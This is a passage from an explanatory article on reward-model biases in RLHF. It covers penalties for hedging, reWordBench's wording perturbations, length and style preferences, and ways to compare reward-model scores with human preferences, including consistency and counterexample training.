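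Within one dataset, these levels were fairly stable. An average calculated on part of a dataset predicted the confidence of sentences in the rest with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the average came from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In all 13 models, the confidence behind a given phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "I think" therefore usually reflects more confidence in an answer to an easy question than in an answer to a hard one.

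Different hedges also went with much the same level of confidence, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged over nearly the whole scale. The order of the phrases looked more consistent. For most models, the rankings from two datasets had a correlation of at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and when they left it out, the correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.86 to 0.39. (Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, at 0.77 before and 0.78 after.)

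Much of the reliable information thus seems to come from whether a model hedges at all, and much less from which hedge it uses. This is evidence that removing hedges does harm, because penalizing every hedge trains away the part of the signal that is most reliable across tasks. It also suggests that a developer would gain little from teaching a reward model to score "probably" above "maybe".

Liu and Cohan's measure captures consistency but not truth. A language model that wrongly names Nouadhibou in all ten samples counts as fully confident, so its answer wouldn't call for a hedge. Readers then get no warning from the policy's uncertainty, and the reward model can help only if it scores the wrong city lower.

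## Testing what unusual wording does to the score

Adding a hedge changes an answer's meaning because it expresses doubt about the claim. When rewording leaves the meaning the same, a reward model should give the answer about the same score. A developer can test this by scoring the original and reworded answers with the same prompt and subtracting one score from the other.

A single rewording proves little, since almost any two sentences score slightly differently. Comparing ten or twenty versions of a correct answer with as many versions of a wrong one is a better test. Suppose versions of the correct answer, "It's Nouakchott", score between −0.5 and 1.5, and versions of the wrong answer, "It's Nouadhibou", score between −1.4 and 0.6. The correct answers score about 0.9 higher on average, but a correct answer whose wording lowers its score can still score below many of the wrong ones.

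### Twenty-eight changes to a public test

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the comparisons in RewardBench and measured how each affected ranking accuracy. It tested seven reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three language models that read both responses and name the better one. All ten were among the top models on RewardBench in December 2024.

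Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as putting spaces around every punctuation mark or adding a made-up Twitter handle. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The other nine are aimed at programs, mathematics or harmful requests.

The templates keep the meaning by design. For paraphrases, the team instructed Llama-3-70B to keep the meaning exactly the same. For translated text, text turned into speech and back, and text with a missing word, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 on an automatic measure with a maximum of 1. They also checked some examples by hand. These steps don't rule out a change of meaning. For example, deleting "not" from a long response reverses a claim but would probably lower the similarity very little.

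The table shows two Skywork models' ranking accuracy before and after some of the changes. The first is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, older than the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested, and the second is a 70-billion-parameter model that compares responses directly.

| Change | Reward model, 8B | Comparing model, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
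| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Into Spanish and back, five times | 90% → 75% | 92% → 79% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Code: "bad" on the better program, "good" on the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

Answer formatting can explain the mathematics result. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model that scored boxes higher would get all of these comparisons right without doing any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from just over 95% to 73%. This was the largest fall among the ten models, one of which gained a point. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored well above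 chance, so it detects something besides the format. It may not be detecting correctness, though, because the swap leaves every other difference in style between the solutions in place.

In the last row, the team added the comment "# bad" to each line of the better Python program and "# good" to each line of the worse one. Python ignores comments, so both programs work as before. Yet eight of the ten models then ranked most pairs wrongly. When both programs had the comment "# bad", the 8-billion-parameter model stayed at 93%. That model's score therefore depends heavily on statements in a response about its own quality, as it does with hedges.

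Another test swaps letters for look-alikes, such as a Latin "e" for the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A reader sees no difference, but the network receives different and much rarer tokens. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 63% for most of the models. Although few chatbot answers contain such letters, this result is the clearest evidence that a reward model can fail on text that is unfamiliar but no worse.

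Most of the models lost 8 to 16 points when Llama-3-70B paraphrased both responses, often more than they lost to typos in nearly a third of the words. This result is harder to interpret because the paraphrasing may have improved a clumsy rejected response or made a well-written chosen one blander. If annotators had chosen a response for its phrasing, a paraphrase could keep its meaning and still remove the reason for the choice. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the paraphrasing rather than the reward models.

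Changes that should have no effect can also raise accuracy. One reward model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after the team added phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of the prompt and both responses. After 18 of the 28 changes, the reward model that was most accurate on the original comparisons no longer ranked first among the seven.

Changing the prompt can change a reward model's scores even if the responses stay the same. Fein and colleagues ended each prompt with a list of four possible answers and moved the correct one from first to last. On grade-school math problems, this changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24 percentage points, AllenAI-Llama-8B's by 18 and the older DeBERTa model's by 37. On the MMLU exam questions, the first two models' accuracy changed by only 2 and 3 points. The effect was larger on the math problems probably because the models' scores for right and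 wrong answers are closer together there.

### Why ranking accuracy can hide a penalty

Most of these tests say little about what happens to a single reworded answer, because they change both responses in the same way. Let d be the change in a response's score when it is reworded. For responses A and B:

new gap = old gap + d_A − d_B

If the rewording lowers the scores of the correct and wrong answers equally, the gap between them stays the same and ranking accuracy doesn't change, however large the penalty is. Suppose "It's Nouakchott" scores 1.2, "It's Nouadhibou" scores 0.1, and odd wording lowers either score by 1.5. The oddly worded answers score −0.3 and −1.4, so the correct one still ranks first. But in best-of-n selection, the oddly worded correct answer may compete with a plainly worded wrong one, which scores higher (0.1 versus −0.3).

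In an appendix, Wu and colleagues therefore also plot how each response's own score changes. They found large changes under many of the transformations, including some that hardly affected accuracy. They warn that such changes could make reinforcement learning unstable.

These plots need careful interpretation because a reward model's scores are comparable only within one prompt. Most of the 28 transformations change the prompt, either alone or along with the responses. The reward model may then add a different offset to every score, which would look like an effect of the new wording. Only five transformations leave the prompt unchanged, one that swaps answer formats and four that change code.

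The format swap therefore gives the best evidence about single answers. Correct solutions scored much lower when their final answer was taken out of its box, and incorrect solutions scored higher when theirs was put in one. A correct, fluent solution can lose points just because its final answer isn't in a box.

The plots may also understate some changes because the team passed scores through the logistic function to compare models. A drop from 1 to −2 becomes a drop from 0.73 to 0.12, but an equal drop from 8 to 5 becomes one from 0.9997 to 0.993. Scores can be this high. In Fein and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the chosen responses in RewardBench 2 an average score of 18.

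### Training paraphrases to similar scores

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2's ratings instead of choices between responses, so the basic loss is the squared difference between the score and the rating s. They then had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response y into a new version y′ and added a second term:

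loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term is zero when both versions get the same score. Its weight α was 10 in the main experiments. For comparison, the team also trained a model that treats each paraphrase as an extra training example with the same rating:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

The two losses can rank a pair of reward models in opposite order. Suppose a response is rated 3.0, and one reward model scores it 3.4 and its paraphrase 2.6, while another scores both 2.0.

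| Scores for the response and its paraphrase | Loss with the consistency term | Loss with extra examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 and 2.6 | 0.16 + 6.4 = 6.56 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| 2.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |

With the consistency term, training favors the model that scores both wordings alike, even though its scores are further from the rating. This should make scores steadier but somewhat less accurate, and the results show both effects. The next table compares ordinary training with consistency training on the four parts of RewardBench. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the team paraphrased the text.

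| Part of RewardBench | Training | Original accuracy | Average accuracy after changes | Lost to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat | consistency | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 |
| Hard chat | ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Hard chat | consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 |
| Safety | ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Safety | consistency | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 |
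| Reasoning | ordinary | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | consistency | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 |

With consistency training, average accuracy after the changes was higher on three of the four parts, although the model had trained on paraphrases and never on typos, quotation marks or misleading code comments. This is the best argument for the method, because it suggests that the second term made the scores less sensitive to surface details in general.

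But a smaller loss of accuracy isn't always an improvement. On safety, the average loss over all changes shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because the consistency-trained model started from a lower accuracy, and after the changes it was 2.2 points worse than the ordinary model. On hard chat questions, the loss to paraphrase barely changed, so the consistency-trained model probably ranked fewer paraphrased pairs correctly than the ordinary one. The reasoning figures for paraphrase are puzzling, because this part consists of mathematics and code, which the team's list of transformations excludes from paraphrasing.

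A developer could add the same consistency term to the Bradley-Terry loss, but would need to choose its weight carefully. Ratings roughly fix the scale of the scores, but a model trained only on comparisons can reduce the consistency term by shrinking all its scores toward each other. This makes its predicted probabilities less confident without making its rankings any steadier.

The team also tested whether steadier scores lead to better responses. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt and selected one with each reward model. Llama-3-70B compared the two selected responses, and the consistency-trained model's choice won up to 59% of the time. Language models that judge responses often favor longer ones, so the team repeated the comparison with pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were then 58% and 57% in two best-of-n tests, and 52% when the team fine-tuned a language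 model on the selected responses. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the margin of error is at least 6 points, and no people judged the responses.

### What a longer answer does to the score

Rewording an answer usually changes its length, and a reward model may respond to the length instead of the wording. Fein and colleagues measured this with grade-school math problems. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked the same model to expand each correct solution without changing the answer. The expanded versions averaged 477 words.

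The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution expanded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

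The old DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for longer solutions. It would presumably have picked expanded wrong solutions just as often. Developers trained the other four models on data chosen to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can introduce a bias toward short ones.

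An expanded solution to a simple problem is a worse answer than the concise version, so a reward model should score it lower, but still above a wrong solution. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the expanded solution above the wrong one only slightly more often than chance. Some of the drop may be due to mistakes, since a language model can introduce one when it adds 300 words to a correct solution. Expanding the incorrect solutions too would show how much of the effect is due to length alone.

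These reward models penalize padding, but they do not always give shorter answers higher scores. Extra words can add useful detail to travel advice, though not to arithmetic. Fein and colleagues also scored 64 responses to each of several hundred open-ended prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between score and length was −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the Skywork model tended to score longer answers slightly higher on these prompts, even though it penalized padded mathematics.

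These data also show that pooling responses to different prompts can be misleading. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.10 within prompts but 0.32 when the team pooled all the responses. Prompts differ in how long their answers tend to be and in the offset that a reward model adds to their scores. If these two differences are correlated, pooling produces a correlation between score and length that doesn't reflect how the model compares answers to the same prompt.

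### Common words and familiar styles

A reward model starts out as a language model, trained to give common text a high probability, and its scores may still partly favor common text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as the response. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

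Christian and colleagues then checked whether more common English words scored higher. Common words tend to be more positive, and a positive word is a better answer to a question about the greatest thing, so they ran a second analysis that controlled for how positive each word is. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave common words significantly higher scores.

| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | After controlling for positive meaning |
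|---|---|---|
| the best thing | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| the worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Common words tend to be positive, so for the two positive prompts, much of the apparent preference for common words was a preference for positive ones. The "worst" prompt provides better evidence that frequency itself matters. Positive words are bad answers to it, which lowers the scores of common words, and the effect of frequency became slightly more widespread once the team controlled for this.

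The effect does not look strong or stable. The number of models with a frequency effect differed between the "best" and "greatest" prompts, even though the two words mean nearly the same here and the scores for the two prompts were highly correlated in every model. Rare words can also score very well. "Sonder", an obscure word for the realization that strangers have lives as full as one's own, scored close to "love" in the smallest reward model. Rare words are also often strange answers, and controlling for positive meaning doesn't separate rarity from strangeness. One-word responses are also weak evidence about unusual phrasing in a full sentence.

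Researchers have also studied whether reward models favor text that resembles the output of a particular language model. According to Fein and colleagues, Malik and colleagues (2026) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. They also found that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy start from the same language model. A shared preference for certain styles could explain part of this, but a reward model may also be more accurate on text similar to its base model's output.

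Fein and colleagues used a finer measure, based on how predictable a response is to each of ten language models. For model m, this is the log-probability of the response divided by its size in bytes, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently:

s_m = log P_m(y|x) / bytes(y)

They then subtracted the median of the same measure for the other nine models. This corrects for simple, common sentences, which are predictable to every model. A high result means the response is more predictable to model m than to the others, so it presumably resembles m's writing. The team calculated this for 4,800 responses by 24 language models and correlated it with the scores from their five reward models.

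| Reward model | Its own base model's style | Qwen2.5-7B's style | Lowest correlation with any style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 0.18 | −0.23 |

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across the ten styles, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the responses rank. The strongest, 0.37, corresponds to 14%. All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, although none was built on it, which fits poorly with the idea that a reward model simply favors its own base model. Fein and colleagues suspect that the styles in the training data matter, since many public comparison datasets contain responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

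They describe the result as contamination of the scores by style, but their analysis can't separate style from quality. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models had their lowest correlations with Llama 2, the oldest family in the test, and responses that sound like Llama 2 may score low because they are worse. They also pooled responses to 2,400 prompts, the procedure that tripled the correlation with length. They had two responses to every prompt, so they could have checked whether the response closer to Qwen2.5-7B's style scored higher within each pair.

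### When people prefer familiar text

A preference for familiar text could also come from the annotators. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), found that human preference data favors familiar text. It calls this typicality bias and uses it to explain part of the loss of variety in a language model's writing after training on preferences.

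How to remove the preference depends on where it comes from. If it is left over from the base model's training, more comparisons should weaken it, because each one that contradicts it pushes the scores the other way. If annotators themselves prefer familiar text, more of their comparisons would strengthen it, and the reward model would be predicting their choices correctly.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training on preferences also makes a language model favor predictable writing. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with a model from each stage of training. Each model wrote short stories, then acted as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare responses) on pairs of stories by the other family.

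Training clearly made the writing more predictable. As measured by a language model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the untrained base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were about 24% less surprising. But when asked which story was better, no judge became even one percentage point more likely after training to pick the more predictable one, though the data don't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

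This is some evidence against a strong learned preference for predictable text, but the judges were small LLMs, not reward models. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a judge could have preferred a story for its quality rather than its predictability. To separate the two, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that differed only in how predictable they were, but failed.

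Their most effective method was to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model pick unlikely tokens more often. The stories became much less predictable, but some became incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a paragraph later someone has erased it. The two researchers rated four such stories without knowing how each was produced, and gave them 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence. The four ordinary stories they were paired with all got 5.

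They also picked ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable than others on the same prompt. Two of the four they rated made little sense, but another scored 4.5 and beat its more predictable partner. Over all eight pairs, the researchers preferred the more predictable story six times. A judge or reward model that made the same choices would often be right, but a test that measured only predictability would make it look biased toward familiar text.

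### Telling unfamiliar wording from worse wording

To find out whether a reward model penalizes unfamiliar wording itself, a developer needs some versions of an answer that change its familiarity but not its quality, and others that change both. The table gives examples for "It's Nouakchott".

| Version | What changes | Should the score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| It's Nouakchott, with one Cyrillic letter | tokens that the reader can't see | no |
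| Nouakchott's the one you're after. | less common phrasing, just as clear | hardly |
| The administrative seat of the aforementioned state is Nouakchott. | rare and needlessly heavy wording | yes, somewhat |
| Nouakchott it's. | broken grammar | yes |

If the second version's score drops as much as the last one's, the reward model is penalizing unfamiliar wording as heavily as bad grammar. None of the four versions should score below the plain wrong answer, "It's Nouadhibou".

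A language model's average surprise per token measures how unfamiliar each version is. The surprise for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the model has to read the prompt first. Without the prompt, the opening words of any text are hard to predict, so short answers look unusual just for being short. A one-word story, "Silence", got a very high surprise score when the model hadn't read the prompt.

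They also recommend checking that the judge can recognize bad text at all. They paired each story in a set with a copy whose words were in random order. Every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better, but one of the Zephyr models chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which was more creative. A reward model scores an answer without being asked such a question, but scrambling the answer's words is still a useful check. If the score barely drops, it probably depends too little on word order for subtler tests of wording to mean much.

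Finding out whether an unfamiliar wording is worse requires readers to compare it with a plain version without seeing the scores. How surprising the wording is can't show this. If the readers split evenly between the two versions, the scores should be about equal, and a large gap is mostly the reward model's error.

The choice of readers matters most when the unfamiliar wording is a dialect. In African American English, "Nouakchott the capital" is grammatical because speakers can leave out "is". Deleting a random word from "Nouakchott is the capital", as one of the transformations in reWordBench does, can produce the same text. The reward model has to give both the same score if the prompt is the same, so a penalty meant for mistakes would also fall on correct dialect. Annotators who don't speak the dialect may also treat it as a mistake, and the reward model would then learn the penalty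 from their comparisons.

None of the 28 transformations rewrites text in another dialect. To test whether a reward model penalizes a dialect, a developer could ask its speakers to write the same answer in the dialect and in standard English, and have other speakers confirm that the two versions are equally clear and confident. The test should use prompts in both varieties, because a user who writes in a dialect may want an answer in it, while another user may not. Adding a version with random typos would show whether the reward model scores the dialect better than careless typing.

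## Checking whether people share the model's preference

When a hedge or an odd phrase lowers an answer's score, the reward model is right if people dislike such answers as much as the score implies. People may dislike them only mildly, in which case the score is too low. Or they may not dislike them at all, and the model has learned a preference that people don't hold. The score looks the same in all three cases, so the developer has to ask people how much they dislike such answers.

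### Asking people about the same pairs

The developer writes pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as a hedge, and has several people choose between the two responses in each pair. The reward model scores the same responses, and the logistic function turns each score difference into a predicted chance that a person picks the hedged response. The average of these predictions can then be compared with the share of votes that the hedged responses actually got. Suppose the model's average prediction is 10%:

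| Hedged responses' share of the votes | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 11% | People dislike hedges, and the model predicts this correctly. |
| 42% | People mildly dislike hedges, and the model exaggerates. |
| 55% | People don't dislike hedges, and the model has learned a preference they don't hold. |

Just counting how often the hedged response scores lower can make a good model look extreme. If 60% of people prefer the plain response in every pair, a perfect reward model scores the plain response higher in 100% of pairs, even though its predictions of 60% are exactly right.

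With 300 votes, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. That is easily small enough to distinguish 11% from 42%, but only just small enough to distinguish 42% from an even split. Votes on the same pair tend to agree, so the real margin is wider.

Rewriting a response to add a hedge can accidentally change other things. To guard against this, *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds each feature to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both scores move as expected. An accidental change is unlikely to raise the first score and also lower the second.

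Another way to avoid such accidents is to use responses that nobody rewrote. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, and keeps pairs in which people voted against the longer answer. That answer must be at least 1.3 times as long as the other and have at least as much formatting. However, a reward model that always scored the shorter answer higher would get every pair right. To detect this bias, a developer would also need pairs in which people chose the longer answer.

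People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same response 68% of the time. Like disagreement between annotators, this inconsistency limits a reward model's ranking accuracy. The limit here is about 80% if every choice is equally likely to change. The sample is small, and the comparisons were about how a chatbot uses its memory of the user, where people's preferences may be less stable than on other matters.

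Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some choices reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that choices are usually sound when one response is clearly better. A choice between two correct answers, one with a hedge, is less clear-cut, so it's worth showing people some pairs twice, with the order of the responses swapped, before concluding that the reward model is wrong when it disagrees with the majority.

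Repeating pairs doesn't catch every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent. When judging hedged answers, one person may take "better" to mean that the answer comes quickly, while another may take it to mean that the reader knows how far to trust it. Asking annotators to write a reason for each choice can reveal the difference.

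### Skew and miscalibration rate

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compare reward models with people using two simple rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the response with the feature scores higher. People have a skew too, which is the share of pairs in which most of them choose that response. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. (It measures disagreement, and has nothing to do with the calibration error of a policy's stated confidence.)

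The following table applies both rates to invented data, with three people judging a plain and a hedged answer to each question.

| Question | Votes for the hedged answer | Effect of the hedge on the score | People choose | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Mauritania | 1 of 3 | −1.6 | plain | plain |
| The boiling point of water | 0 of 3 | −0.9 | plain | plain |
| The cause of a long-lasting cough | 2 of 3 | −0.7 | hedged | plain |
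| The date of the *Iliad* | 1 of 3 | +0.2 | plain | hedged |
| Next year's wheat price | 3 of 3 | −0.3 | hedged | plain |

People choose the hedged answer in two of the five pairs, so their skew is 40%, compared with 20% for the model. The model's preferences differ from theirs on the last three pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 60%.

A developer needs both rates because people and the model can have equal skews and still disagree on every pair. If each chooses the hedged answer in half of the pairs, the miscalibration rate can be anything from 0%, when they choose it in the same half, to 100%, when they choose it in opposite halves.

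The miscalibration rate also needs something to compare it with. If the model has skew m and people have skew h, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree in this share of pairs:

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

The miscalibration rate for the table is 44%. Even a perfect reward model would score above zero, because people disagree. For example, if 60% of people prefer the plain answer in every pair, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still pick the hedged answer 35% of the time, so a perfect model would have a miscalibration rate of 35%.

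### Five features and four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that both responses in a pair carried any traces of GPT-4o's rewriting.

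Three people judged each pair. They could call it a tie, and they had to give a reason. For four of the features, the judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, paid about $15 an hour. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, which most crowdworkers know little about, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same set of comparisons, published by Skywork.

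On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The features differed widely:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people's | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% |

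(The limit for length follows from the average and the other four rates.)

A low disagreement rate for structure is easy to reach, because people chose the more structured answer about nine times in ten. A model that always chose it would disagree with them only about 10% of the time. For length, choices unrelated to people's would give a disagreement rate of 53%. The models did better than that, which suggests that they share some of people's sense of which answers should be longer. For jargon, unrelated choices would give 49%, and the models did no better. They chose the answer with jargon more than twice as often as people did, and their choices didn't predict where people wanted it.

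The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges made the same choice in about 57% of vagueness pairs, but only 22% of sycophancy pairs and 16% of length pairs. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. The majority choice is therefore an unreliable standard for sycophancy and length, and much of the models' disagreement with it may be noise. The judgments on vagueness are the most consistent, but they come from three researchers who knew what the study was looking for. I would put the most weight on jargon, where outside judges agreed more often than chance and the gap in skew is large.

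The team also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the response with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The opposite signs suggest that, on the whole, the models had learned a preference that the judges didn't hold, rather than exaggerating a mild human one.

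The training data may help explain this. In a sample of 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons, when only one response was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one response contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with jargon in only about a fifth of pairs. Perhaps the annotators chose answers that showed more knowledge, which also tend to contain more technical terms. As in the earlier example with a hedge and an error, the reward model could separate knowledge from jargon only with pairs that differ in jargon alone.

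### Vague answers and hedged answers

A vague answer need not contain a hedge, so the result for vagueness can be consistent with the tests in which reward models penalized hedges. If the question is about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces the fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. A vague answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sense lists many benefits, such as better health and greater well-being, without explaining any of them. GPT-4o's instructions for writing the vague versions were to touch on many aspects and sound comprehensive, with no mention of uncertainty.

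Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in the training data because they are hard to prove wrong. A hedged answer that names a city can still be proved wrong, and the hedge draws attention to that possibility. A policy trained against a reward model that prefers vague answers and penalizes hedges would learn to sound sure while making few specific claims. A developer who measured "caution" as one feature would miss this because the two tendencies would partly cancel out.

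Hedging is also easy to confuse with not answering. When Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to respond cautiously, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. People who reject such responses may object to the missing answer rather than the doubt. A test of hedging should therefore compare responses that give the same answer and are equally specific.

### Training on counterexamples

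Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy starts with ordinary comparisons in which neither response has the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add the feature, and the chosen response stays as it was. The reward model then trains on these new comparisons, in which the response with the feature is always the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0. The model has them in the right order, so training on this comparison produces a gradient of only 0.27 on each score. If making the rejected response vague raises its score to 1.5, the order is wrong and the gradient rises to 0.62, so the comparison changes the model most when vagueness has put the rejected response ahead.

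The team used 500 to 1,000 such comparisons per feature and added 250 ordinary ones for structure and jargon. The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration rate | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
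| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the training did little damage elsewhere that this test can detect. Training on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well, and brought the skew for jargon down to 23%, close to the 20.9% for people.

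The method lowers the model's skew toward a feature whether or not people like that feature. The models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and after training they chose them less often than people did. A developer should measure people's skew before deciding to correct a preference. If the method were used on hedges in the same way, it would add a hedge to the rejected response and increase the penalty for hedging.

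### Do people dislike hedges?

Zhou and colleagues gave an early account of how annotators' dislike of hedges might pass to chatbots. They searched four datasets used to train an OpenAssistant reward model for phrases that express doubt (hedges) or certainty (strengtheners). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the annotators seem to have disliked doubt without favoring certainty.

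This difference is small. If there are as many chosen texts as rejected ones, 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, which corresponds to a score penalty of about 0.12. Even that may overstate how much people dislike hedging, because language models presumably hedge more when they don't know the answer, and annotators may have rejected those texts for being wrong. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, judging by its name, so some of these choices may not have come from people.

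The reward model's scores look far more extreme, with plain statements averaging almost 6 points more than hedges. These scores don't establish that the model greatly exaggerated people's faint dislike of hedges, because the responses were only openings such as "I think it's", and none named a city. Reward models are rarely trained on such fragments, so some of the gap may reflect how unfinished each one looked. Newer reward models also penalize hedges in complete answers, so the direction is credible, but these scores can't show how much a hedge lowers a correct answer's score.

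More recent evidence suggests that how people feel about hedges depends on who they are and what they ask about. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for the differences between two responses that predict which one people choose. They trained a network to describe each pair using a handful of features, had a language model put the features into words, and estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

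| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 point | 12% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points | 23% |

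People preferred directness in HH-RLHF and on Reddit, but neutrality in PRISM, where they had conversations about values. A developer who mixes such datasets trains the reward model on conflicting preferences, and which one the model learns may depend on the proportions of the mix.

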